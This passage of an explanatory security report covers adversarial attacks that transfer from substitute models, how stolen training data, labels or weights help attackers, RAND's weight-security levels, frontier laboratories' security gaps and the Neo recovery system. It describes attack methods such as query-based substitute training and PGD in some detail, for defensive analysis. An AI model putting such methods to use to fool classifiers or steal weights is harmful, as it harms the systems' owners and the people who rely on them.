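The length of $g$ depends only on the target model, and the model's owner can shorten it. In a network that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, a stronger penalty on large weights made the gradients smaller and lowered the error rate under attack. In the example above, halving $\lVert g\rVert$ to 2 would leave the white-box attacker with a rise of 1.0, which is still enough to succeed, but would cut the substitute's rise from 0.8 to 0.4, which is too little. Making a model smoother can therefore stop an attacker who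 has only the data before it stops one who has the weights.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* also considers how much the substitute's loss depends on the particular examples used to train it. Two networks that learn from different samples of the same kind of data can have quite different losses at the same altered input. An attack that is the best possible against one may then be a poor one against the other. The paper measures this as the variance of the loss across training sets:

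$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_D(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_D(x,y)\big]^2$$

$L_D$ is the loss of a substitute trained on dataset $D$, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over many such datasets. Stealing the real dataset removes the differences due to training data, but the substitute is still not a copy because its architecture and the random numbers that training starts from can differ.

The same analysis affects how a thief should attack. An attacker with the weights can stop as soon as the model errs, but a thief with only the data cannot see where the target's decision boundary lies. The thief therefore does better to use the whole permitted change and make the substitute model as confident as possible in a wrong answer. Starting the search from several points also helps, since a single search may stop at a weakness that only the substitute has.

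### The cost of missing the weights

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) measures this situation directly. A deepfake detector is a classifier that decides whether a picture of a face is real or faked. The researchers, at the French defence and technology company Thales, trained five detectors with different designs on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and faked faces. They then built adversarial examples on each detector, changing no pixel value by more than 9 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tested them on all five.

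| Attack | Built on the target itself | Built on a different design trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, four steps | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| FPBA, designed for deepfake detectors | 85.8% | 59.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 71.7% | 56.5% |

Each figure is the share of altered pictures that the target misclassified. The right-hand column gives results for an attacker who stole the dataset but guessed the architecture wrongly. With PGD, that attacker's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower than that of someone who had the weights. The results in the other two rows are less impressive than they look, because a detector that answered at random would also misclassify half the pictures.

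Serrano and colleagues also report two "cross-dataset" results, in which PGD's success rate fell to 65.1 percent when the attacker's and target's detectors shared a design and 66.7 percent when they did not. All the detectors, including the attacker's, were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from another dataset, Celeb-DF-v2. The experiment therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that an attacker does not need data like the defender's. The drop reflects the unfamiliar images, on which the detectors were less reliable even without an attack, rather than the effect of training a substitute on other data.

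Serrano and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defense by retraining each detector on a mixture of 80 percent ordinary pictures and 20 percent adversarial ones. When they used PGD on several designs to make the adversarial pictures, the attacks' average success rate across designs fell from 68.7 to 14.4 percent, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. On pictures from Celeb-DF-v2, however, the same training lowered the success rate only from 55.8 to 54.1 percent, and some other mixtures made the detectors easier to fool.

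The figure of 14.4 percent also depends on the attacker not copying the defence, because all the test pictures came from detectors with ordinary training. A thief who knew about the adversarial training could train the substitute the same way. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of a hardened classifier on the same data, and the copy with the same hardening was a far better substitute than the ordinary one. The copies differed in their training recipe, which developers often store in the same place as the dataset.

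### A small sample, public data or none

A thief may get only part of a dataset, or none of it. In the DeepSteal tests, the target model normally erred on about 7 percent of pictures. An attacker with 8 percent of the data and no leaked bits raised that to 37.4 percent, and an attacker with the real weights raised it to 100 percent.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks* shows how an attacker with almost no data can make up the difference by asking the target for labels. The target was a digit recogniser that the researchers had trained through MetaMind, an online service, on 50,000 examples. They could see only the label it gave each picture. They began with 100 digits that they had drawn themselves on a laptop's trackpad, ten for each digit, and then repeated a short cycle:

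1. Ask the target to label every picture in the set.
2. Train a substitute on the pictures and labels.
3. Make a new picture from each old one, and add it to the set.

The new pictures follow the rule

$$x'=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x F_{y}(x)\big)$$

where $F_y$ is the substitute's output for the label $y$ that the target gave, and $\lambda$ is a step of 0.1. Each new picture lies in the direction in which the substitute's answer changes fastest, and so in a region where another label from the target is especially informative. The researchers had also tried adding random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it. The set doubles in each cycle, and six doublings turned 100 pictures into 6,400.

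The final substitute recognised digits with only 67 percent accuracy, yet 78.72 percent of the adversarial examples built on it fooled the MetaMind model. A second attempt, which started from 150 digits in the dataset's official test set, produced a more accurate substitute and raised the success rate to 84.24 percent. Those examples allowed each pixel to change by up to 30 percent of its range, far more than in the deepfake tests. Handwritten digits are also an easy case.

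A test on traffic signs confirmed that a substitute need not be accurate to produce effective attacks. A substitute that began with 500 pictures reached 60.12 percent accuracy, but its attacks transferred at least as well as those from substitutes that began with 1,000 pictures and reached 71.42 percent. The attacks succeeded between 64 and 69 percent of the time. DeepSteal's traffic-sign substitute was almost perfectly accurate but still poor for building attacks, so a thief cannot judge a substitute by its accuracy alone.

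Architecture mattered more in these experiments than the paper suggests when it calls the effect limited. Success rates for the nine substitute designs tested against a digit recogniser ranged from 43.48 to 75.74 percent. A copy of the target's own architecture had the highest rate, and removing the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

The main results are easier to compare side by side, though the tasks and the permitted changes differ too much for an exact ranking:

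| What the attacker has | Source | Inputs the target misjudged | With the target's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data, but a different architecture | Serrano and colleagues | 89.8% | 99.6% |
| Similar training on the same data, against a hardened target | Mądry and colleagues | 35.8% | 50.0% |
| 8 percent of the data and the architecture | Rakin and colleagues | 37.4% | 100% |
| 100 to 150 examples and thousands of queries | *Practical Black-Box Attacks* | 78.7–84.2% | Not reported |

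The attacker with 100 examples did well only because the target answered thousands of questions, and an owner can limit and log those questions. An attacker with the stolen dataset does not need to ask them, because the dataset already contains the labels.

Instead of stealing the training data or querying the target model, an attacker can collect similar data and train a substitute model on it. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied this approach in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* after trying to attack the online services of large technology companies. They didn't know how to train a substitute because they had no idea what data the companies had used. Most earlier experiments had avoided this problem by giving the attacker and the target the same dataset.

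The study used three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorcycles, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing, removed duplicates and mistakes, and kept 10,000 pictures in each set. They then varied whether the attacker's model and the target matched in the source of their pictures, their architecture, and the balance between the two classes. They ran about 13,000 tests of 14 attacks. A mismatch in any of the three made the attacks noticeably less successful, and a difference in class balance could hinder them greatly.

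This result suggests that stolen data can help an attacker even when it looks replaceable. The source of the images mattered, although both search engines supplied pictures of the same ordinary things. An attacker with the stolen dataset does not have to guess the source and can see the balance between classes, but the owner may have changed that balance before training. The dataset does not reveal the model's architecture. Alecci and colleagues also found that simple changes to an image, such as obscuring part of it, were an effective attack that needs neither data nor a substitute model.

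Other attacks have used no relevant data. According to Alecci and colleagues, some researchers have computed changes on paintings, cartoons or medical images that also fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs. Others have generated training pictures with one model and labelled them with the target model, which again requires many queries.

### Where public data makes theft unnecessary

The deepfake experiment illustrates that an attacker may need to steal very little. FaceForensics++ is available to researchers, and the five detectors came from a public collection of code. If a company trained one of these designs on that dataset, an outsider could build the substitute models behind the 89.8 percent figure even if the company encrypted all its files.

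A fine-tuned model carries a similar risk even when the company's own data is private, because an attacker who recognises the public model it was built from can use that model as the substitute, as Huang, Hu and Chen did with phone apps. A company can reduce this risk by not revealing which model it started from, but an attacker can still try the popular ones in turn.

Stolen training data is more useful to an attacker when outsiders cannot easily collect or label similar examples themselves. A bank's fraud records are one case, since only the bank knows which payments turned out to be fraudulent. Cylance's collection of about a billion files is another. Outsiders can gather malware and ordinary programs, but not on that scale or with the company's verdicts on the doubtful ones. Inspection footage from inside a nuclear plant would be hard for most outsiders to imitate, although the plant's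 operator could film the same rooms.

A stolen dataset can also help an attacker who never trains a substitute model. It shows which cases are rare or missing, and the model trained on it is likely to be weakest on those cases. Alecci and colleagues found that attacks on the smaller class seemed to succeed more easily than attacks on the larger one. A thief who found few pictures of people crawling, or of people in heavy rain, in a camera company's dataset could reasonably try those conditions first, without computing a gradient.

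### Labels, preprocessing code and validation sets

Protecting training data includes protecting the labels, which may be more valuable than the images. Without them, an outsider would have to get the same decisions from the model one query at a time. Storing the labels and images separately, under different passwords, would force an intruder to find both.

Preprocessing code converts raw inputs into the form that the model expects. The traffic-sign tests in *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, for example, shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, subtracted the average and rescaled the result. A thief who trains on differently prepared pictures gets a substitute model that responds to different details. The code matters even more for malware detectors, because it determines which thousands of features represent a file. Preprocessing code may look harmless to an administrator because it contains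 no customer data. The worker's source code was among the first things the intruder read at Hugging Face.

Validation and test sets, which developers hold back to measure a model, also help an attacker. They are small and easy to copy, and colleagues often share them to compare results. An attacker may not need the whole set, since the 150 digits that led to the 84.24 percent success rate made up only 1.5 percent of a test set. With a full validation set, a thief can also check whether a substitute model makes the same mistakes that the owner has recorded for the real one. Shared mistakes are a better guide than accuracy to whether attacks developed on the substitute will work on the real model.

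Protecting only the training data or only the model weights is less effective than it seems. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Wang and Luan (2026), stresses that a weakness in either can compromise the other. For example, researchers have reconstructed training examples from models.

Labelling makes training data harder to contain. Developers often pay outside companies to label their examples, and the labellers have to see them. Each contractor's computers may then hold a copy that the developer's own logs and passwords don't cover. Hawkins recommends treating everyone who works with a training system as having highly sensitive access, on a par with database administrators, but few labelling contractors are likely to work under such rules.

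A developer can limit what one theft exposes by giving each contractor only part of the dataset. This gives real protection against an attacker who has nothing else, since a substitute model trained on 8 percent of the data was weak. It protects less if the attacker can also query the finished model, because a few hundred examples may then be enough to start building a substitute.

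## RAND's security levels and the hardening of storage

Splitting a dataset among contractors limits what one theft can expose, but the developer must still protect the complete copy and the weights trained on it. The most detailed public proposal for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

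RAND focused on frontier models, the most capable of their time, and on thieves who would run a stolen model without its developer's restrictions. It left out training data, model architecture and what to do after a theft. Many of its measures would also hinder someone who wants the weights to build adversarial examples, but some work only because frontier models are very large.

### Attackers and their ways in

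RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | A file that makes a server run hidden commands, as at Hugging Face |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Using cloud keys that someone left in a public code repository |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
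| Bypassing the main protections | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the file |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Rebuilding a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Recording a processor's emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Opening the machine, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that has access to the files |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

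Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a test server.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) to stop each one. A later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprints the definitions:

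| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | State-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
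| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders belong with the criminal groups because stopping them takes a similar investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a criminal group but already has access.

The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic protections. They gave individual hackers at most a 20 percent chance of success through bribery, compared with 60 to 80 percent for criminal groups and more than 80 percent for the most capable states. These figures are for a single operation. If five independent attempts each had a 20 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 67 percent of the time:

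$$1-0.8^{5}\approx 0.67$$

The estimates are informed guesses, and the experts disagreed most about states and about methods they seldom see, such as side channels. RAND thinks the estimates may be too low because states keep their best methods secret.

### What each level demands

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. These are the main additions for storage and access:

| Level | Storage | Access |
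|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypt the weights with at least 128-bit keys and keep them mainly in guarded cloud data centres | Admit only relevant staff, and log which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Keep weights only on servers, use 256-bit encryption, and either block copies that break these rules or search for them regularly | Require a physical security key to log in, and keep logs that nobody can edit |
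| SL3 | Use a few central locations and machines that do nothing else | Stop even authorised staff from reading weights directly, and have several people approve each new copy |
| SL4 | Separate the machines physically, limit outgoing data in hardware, and use trusted execution environments | Use simple, specialised hardware for every connection, and wait a day before changing the code that controls access |
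| SL5 | Use a completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | Let nobody work alone, and provide no way to recover a lost key |

SL3 marks the biggest change in daily work. Staff still need to run, study and retrain the model, and RAND suggests three ways to let them do so without giving them the file:

- They use a small, carefully reviewed program that takes an input and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning, the program can also accept and return gradients. A program that returned any single weight on request would fail the review, because someone could request them all in turn.
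- They run whatever code they like beside the weights, but very little data can leave the machine.
- They work freely on a network with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND would limit the second arrangement to 100 people and the third to 50, and would let only 20 people make copies. It also recommends decoys, such as a fake weights file that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, though many experts doubted that these work.

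Limits on outgoing data suit frontier models because their weights can fill a terabyte or more. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying one terabyte would take about 285 years. In a looser example, where each researcher could take out one gigabyte a month, one person would need 83 years, but someone who controlled 50 researchers' accounts would need only 20 months. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 would cut that to five months. Because thieves might take a rounded or partial copy, RAND advises developers to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

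At SL4 the limit covers every connection and is built into the hardware, for example as a low-bandwidth cable, so it still works if an intruder controls all the software. RAND suggests a yearly total of around 5 percent of the weights' size. Trusted execution environments protect the weights while the model runs. Each one should create its own encryption key, run only approved code and output only the model's answers. RAND wanted these environments to resist physical attack too, but the versions on graphics processors did not in 2024, and researchers have since used cheap equipment to defeat several on server processors.

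For SL5, RAND proposes a sealed device modelled on hardware security modules, which let banks and certificate authorities use secret keys without releasing them. The device would hold an entire model, respond to queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no command for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and judged SL5 impossible at the time, even for a company willing to pay for it.

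The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a limit of a few dozen, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. The lower levels therefore have firmer support than the higher ones, although the general direction of SL4 and SL5 is plausible.

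### Small classifiers and private datasets

The limits on outgoing data do little to protect the models in earlier sections. ResNet-18, the image classifier in the DeepSteal experiments, has 11 million weights of one byte each. At 400 kilobytes an hour, an intruder could copy the whole model in about 28 hours. Copying only the first bit of every weight, which was nearly enough for a strong attack, would take less than three and a half hours.

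A stricter limit would interfere with normal use. Five percent of ResNet-18's size is 550 kilobytes, which allows about 1,500 one-byte answers a day for a year. A camera that checks 30 frames a second would use that up in 50 seconds each day. RAND acknowledges that its approach might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous, but small models are already worth stealing for evasion attacks.

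A thief who wants to run a model also needs more of it than one who wants gradients. RAND doubts that 1 percent of a frontier model's weights would be useful for running it. A rough copy is enough to get gradients, and an attacker can sometimes build one from a small part of the model and some training data.

Other measures work as well for small models as for large ones. A developer can keep fewer copies, encrypt them, require two people to approve access and let staff use the model without opening the file. Trusted execution environments are easier to use with small models. ResNet-18 would fit in the 96 megabytes that Intel's older version could protect efficiently, whereas a frontier model has to be spread over many processors.

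RAND left out training data partly because developers often collect it from public websites or buy it, so they don't control it exclusively. That reasoning doesn't apply to a bank's fraud records or footage from a nuclear plant. The owner of such a dataset can use most of the storage measures, but labellers have to see the examples. Researchers who only train models can work without seeing them by sending their training code to a machine beside the data and leaving the finished model there.

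Limits on outgoing data would stop someone from taking millions of photographs quickly, but they protect small samples less well, and a small sample may be enough to start building a substitute model. The 150 handwritten digits used in one attack take up about 118 kilobytes, which someone could copy out in 18 minutes at 400 kilobytes an hour. At the same rate, copying 8 percent of CIFAR-10's training photographs, the share used in DeepSteal, would take about 31 hours.

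### Knowledge held by people

An attacker can also use information that isn't in the weights or the data. Knowing which public model a company fine-tuned may be enough to choose a good substitute, and an employee could reveal that in one sentence. Tests by Mądry and colleagues showed that knowing the target's training recipe also helps.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study how to protect algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They consulted 20 experts and found 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including asking former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The category that covers surveillance and eavesdropping has nine vectors, up from three in the 2024 list, while the four categories for malicious code, credentials and access control have ten in total, down from 15.

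The difference comes from how each asset is stored. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across staff members' memories and the messages, documents and code on many machines. The experts considered human intelligence gathering the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, insecure settings and former employees, because this relies more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

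The main remedy is to limit each person's knowledge to what their work requires. At the second level, teams do this informally. The third level adds formal groups with separate access lists, the fourth adds separate encryption, and the fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive groups. The fifth also restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. A company that makes cameras or antivirus software could hardly justify those last restrictions, but it could stop employees from discussing its model's architecture at conferences.

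These measures protect insights about a model only until the product ships. After that, anyone who reverse-engineers the product can learn the model's architecture and preprocessing steps, as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus engine.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

RAND's first report, published in May 2024, named seven urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and narrowing interfaces. None was widely used at the time, although RAND thought companies could adopt all seven within a year.

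On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing security assessments and two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

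Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to the Free Press Journal. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). In that statement, OpenAI did not specify which attackers these layers can stop, so the evidence about its security is more limited.

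Anthropic has published more about its controls. In October 2024 it described the safeguards it planned for its more dangerous models. An employee who wanted access to weights would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The plan included fake weights as decoys. Anthropic said that many of the planned controls were already in place but did not specify which.

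Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control, so a company can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Anthropic's plans for stronger protection are targets. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but does not promise that the company will reach that level alone. An earlier version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

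In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as early as the start of 2027, so this may happen before the improvements are finished. In May 2026 it postponed part of a project on more ambitious defences by four and a half months to concentrate on the basic improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 relies on, would be feasible within one or two years.

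According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them unauthorised black-box access to Anthropic's models. They used the models, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, for purposes outside their work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, alerted the company, which contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights, so the separate protection around them either held or was never tested.

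To make SL3 easier to adopt, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it into 262 controls, which RAND expects a company can introduce within six to 12 months. RAND adapted the controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so the terms will already be familiar to many security teams.

### Official guidance

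Government advice applies to a wider range of organisations and is less demanding. The NSA's 2025 guidance on AI data recommends encrypting data, classifying it by sensitivity, restricting access accordingly, storing it on certified devices and erasing it securely when it is no longer needed. A hospital or a camera maker could follow this without the budget of an AI laboratory.

Britain's NCSC advises developers to identify, track and protect their AI assets. These include models and datasets, as well as logs, documentation and test results, which may reveal a model's weaknesses. The developer should know where each asset is and which version is in use. Such an inventory might have caught the six unused model files that Wyze left on its V3 Pro camera. It also supports every other control, because a developer can't encrypt or monitor a copy it has forgotten.

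MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS warns that putting a model on an edge device gives attackers more ways to attack it, and suggests running models in the cloud instead. It also suggests preparing their inputs there, so that attackers cannot study the preprocessing code.

### Servers, phones and unattended cameras

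A phone or camera model cannot meet even SL2, which requires the developer to keep weights on servers. RAND does consider models that run on another organisation's premises, but for SL5 it would put those in the sealed devices that did not yet exist. It also sees no point in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The comparison below shows which controls are still useful outside the data centre:

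| Control | Server | Phone | Unattended camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies | Yes, the developer controls how many exist | No, every user has one | No, every camera has one |
| Encryption at rest | Yes, with the key on another machine | Partly, because the owner can copy the decrypted model from memory | Partly, because a key inside the processor protects the memory chip but not a running model |
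| An interface that returns only answers | Yes | Weak, because the owner can inspect the app as it runs | Weak, because a software flaw or debugging port may expose the model |
| Approval by several people | Yes | No, the owner can examine the phone alone | No, whoever takes the camera needs no approval |
| Access logs and decoys | Yes, if the logs are on another machine | No, the owner can work offline | Little, because a thief can disconnect it |
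| Limits on outgoing data | Yes for huge models, but little help for small ones | No, the thief already has the file | No, for the same reason |
| Limits on queries | Yes, for each account | No, the owner can run the extracted model freely | No, for the same reason |
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, if guards also prevent physical attacks | Sometimes, but few app developers can easily use it | Sometimes, but it adds cost and may not fit the model |
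| Tamper sensors that erase the key | Yes | Rarely practical, because the attacker can keep the phone intact | Yes, but false alarms disable the camera |
| Guards and shielded rooms | Yes | No | No guards, though the case can have shielding |
| Isolated network | Yes for research, but not for a public service | No, most apps need a connection | Yes, but it does not protect a stolen camera |

A modern phone has good security hardware, but that hardware protects the owner's data from strangers, and here the owner may be the attacker. A camera's owner usually wants it to work but can't watch it all the time, so tamper sensors and key erasure make more sense in a camera than in a phone.

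Hardware protection achieves little if the attacker can buy an identical camera and take as long as necessary to open it. It is more useful for a device that isn't on sale, such as a safeguards camera or a military drone, because an attacker may get only one and may damage it while opening it. Separate weights for each device would have a similar benefit, but only if they differed enough to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

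A company that ships a smaller model on devices can still protect its training data, its next version and the full-sized original on a server. The value of guarding the original depends on how the company made the smaller model. If it only rounded the original's weights, an attacker may be able to use the smaller model to fool the original within a few queries, however strict the server's access control, as Hong and colleagues found.

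### The price of running the model remotely

If the model runs only on a server, the phone or camera sends each input there and receives an answer. The server has most of the protections the device lacks, and the owner can limit and log queries. An attacker can still use black-box methods or build a substitute model, but can no longer get the weights by opening the device.

Bandwidth is the most obvious cost. A modest video stream of 1.5 megabits per second adds up to about 16 gigabytes a day. Sending one compressed 30-kilobyte picture per second would reduce that to 2.6 gigabytes, which is still a lot for a camera on a mobile connection. The company also has to pay for the servers, whereas a model on the device runs on a processor the customer has already bought.

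A homeowner will hardly notice if a doorbell alert arrives half a second late, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and the delay may sometimes be much longer. Comiter's reasons for putting models in cars and drones therefore still apply.

Remote processing also gives the company its users' pictures or recordings. Apple had tried to avoid this by putting NeuralHash on phones. A trusted execution environment on the server could limit what the company's staff see, but users would have to trust the hardware and whoever controls access to it.

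Finally, the device stops recognising anything when it loses its connection. A burglar who cannot fool the model might cut the cable or jam the Wi-Fi. This is easier to notice than a successful adversarial patch because the server can warn the owner that the camera is offline, but for a drone with a jammed radio link, the warning comes too late.

Many products instead use a small model on the device to select pictures of interest and send only those to a stronger model on a server. This saves bandwidth and keeps the stronger model's weights private, but an attacker who fools the small model stops the picture from reaching the server. Apple's second hash and Wyze's human reviewers had the same weakness.

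A camera could reduce this risk by also uploading one picture a minute for the server's model to check, whatever its own model finds. At 30 kilobytes each, the pictures would total about 43 megabytes a day. An intruder who stayed in view for five minutes would appear in about five of them, and could not have practiced evading the server's model in private. The check would catch only about one in six visits that lasted ten seconds.

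## Neo and recovery after a model has leaked

Checking pictures on a server helps only while the server's model stays secret. If someone steals the model, the owner needs a replacement to keep the service running, and Comiter advised owners to plan for one. Shan and colleagues studied what a safe replacement would need and built a system called Neo to provide it.

### Why retraining is not enough

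The simplest replacement is a new model trained on the same data, but attacks on the old model may still transfer to it. A Google team measured how often this happens with Magika, a neural network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published the weights that Gmail was using, so everyone had the same access to them as someone who had stolen them.

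In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) changed ten bytes in each file to fool one copy of Magika. The altered files fooled a retrained copy 35 percent of the time, while an attack on the target's own weights succeeded 90 percent of the time. An attacker who trained many copies and altered each file to fool all of them did almost as well as one with the target's weights.

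New training data would make the replacement model differ more from the leaked one, but collecting it may take too much time and money. Shan and colleagues give the example of HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions that took 20 years to collect from two sites in Austria and Australia. Building the Cancer Genome Atlas has taken 17 years and $500 million.

Neo is also meant to allow for repeated thefts. Its measure, the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), counts how many times a model can leak before attacks built on the leaked versions defeat its replacement. An NBR of 0 means the owner can't recover even once.

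### How Neo makes a new version

Neo trains several versions of a model with the same architecture and task data, but adds different "hidden data" to each one. The hidden data comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns lists of random numbers into realistic pictures. Similar lists produce similar pictures, so the owner can get a group of related pictures by sampling lists close to a randomly chosen one.

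In the experiments, the GAN produced faces. For a classifier of everyday objects, the owner might label one group of invented faces "ship" and another group "frog". The next version would learn from other groups. Training minimises the loss on both kinds of data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{x\in X_{\mathrm{task}}}\ell\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{x\in X^{l}_{\mathrm{hidden}}}\ell\big(F_\theta(x),l\big)$$

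$F_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label of a real picture, and $l$ is the label that the owner has assigned to a group of invented pictures. $\lambda$ sets how much the invented pictures count. The invented pictures barely affect the model's answers on real ones, but they change how its loss varies elsewhere, including where adversarial examples lie. An extra training term makes the network represent real and invented pictures similarly, so that an attacker can't easily isolate the effect of the hidden data.

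When a version leaks, the owner retires it and deploys another. The leaked version stays on the server as part of a filter.

### The filter's rule

An attacker searches for an altered input that has a very low loss on the leaked version. The same input may fool the new version too, but it usually fits the new version less well. The filter looks for this difference. If versions 1 to $i$ have leaked and the new version gives input $x$ the label $y$, the filter calculates

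$$\Delta_{\max}(x)=\max_{j=1,\dots,i}\Big[\ell\big(F_{i+1}(x),y\big)-\ell\big(F_j(x),y\big)\Big]$$

and flags the input if the result is at least a threshold $T$. The owner sets $T$ using ordinary inputs, for example so that the filter wrongly flags 5 percent of them.

The loss here is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is a version's confidence in the label. The difference is therefore $\ln(p_{\mathrm{old}}/p_{\mathrm{new}})$, which depends only on how many times as confident the old version is. These invented figures show how the filter would work after one leak, with a threshold of 0.5:

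| Input | Old version's confidence in the new version's label | New version's confidence | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | Passes |
| Attack that transfers weakly | 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Flagged |
| Attack that transfers strongly | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.29 | Passes and succeeds |
| Attack that does not transfer | 0.001 | 0.90 | −6.80 | Passes, but gets the correct label |

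Because confidence can't exceed 1, a threshold of 0.5 can catch only inputs on which the new version's confidence is below about 0.61. Neo therefore depends on transferred attacks leaving the new version unsure. They did so in tests on CIFAR10's small photographs, where the difference stayed below 0.5 for ordinary pictures but was about 1.62 for PGD examples after one leak, which means the old version was about five times as confident as the new one.

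### The proof of a lower bound

For a simplified case, Shan and colleagues proved that the difference must exceed a certain size. They treat the leaked version $F$ and the new version $G$ as parallel straight lines near the altered input $x'$, with $G$ higher by $D$. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the value $y$ that the attacker wants.

The attacker has optimised $x'$ on $F$, so the loss there is at most some small number $\gamma$. The remaining error, $r=y-F(x')$, therefore lies between $-\sqrt{\gamma}$ and $\sqrt{\gamma}$. On $G$ the error is $r-D$, and the difference in loss is

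$$(r-D)^2-r^2=D(D-2r)\;\ge\;D\big(D-2\sqrt{\gamma}\big)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and $D$ is 0.4, the difference is at least 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.08, eight times the largest loss the attacker left on $F$. If $r$ is also equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the difference exceeds 0.088 with 95 percent probability. But if $D$ is only 0.15 for the same $\gamma$, the bound falls to −0.0075 and no longer guarantees a positive difference. The purpose of the hidden data is to keep the versions far enough apart to prevent this.

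Real networks are nonlinear, and two versions rarely have the same slope. The proof also uses squared loss, while the filter uses the logarithm of the confidence. The proof explains why the filter can work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

### Seven to ten breaches

Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model for each of four image tasks. The attacker had every leaked version and its filter, knew how Neo worked, and had 10 percent of the original training data. The attacker used PGD, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and EAD, which all search for small changes to an image that would make the model give a particular wrong label.

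The hidden data lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Without the filter, it did little to stop attacks, since adversarial examples built on leaked versions still fooled the next version 86.6 percent of the time on average. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3 percent of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 5 percent of ordinary inputs.

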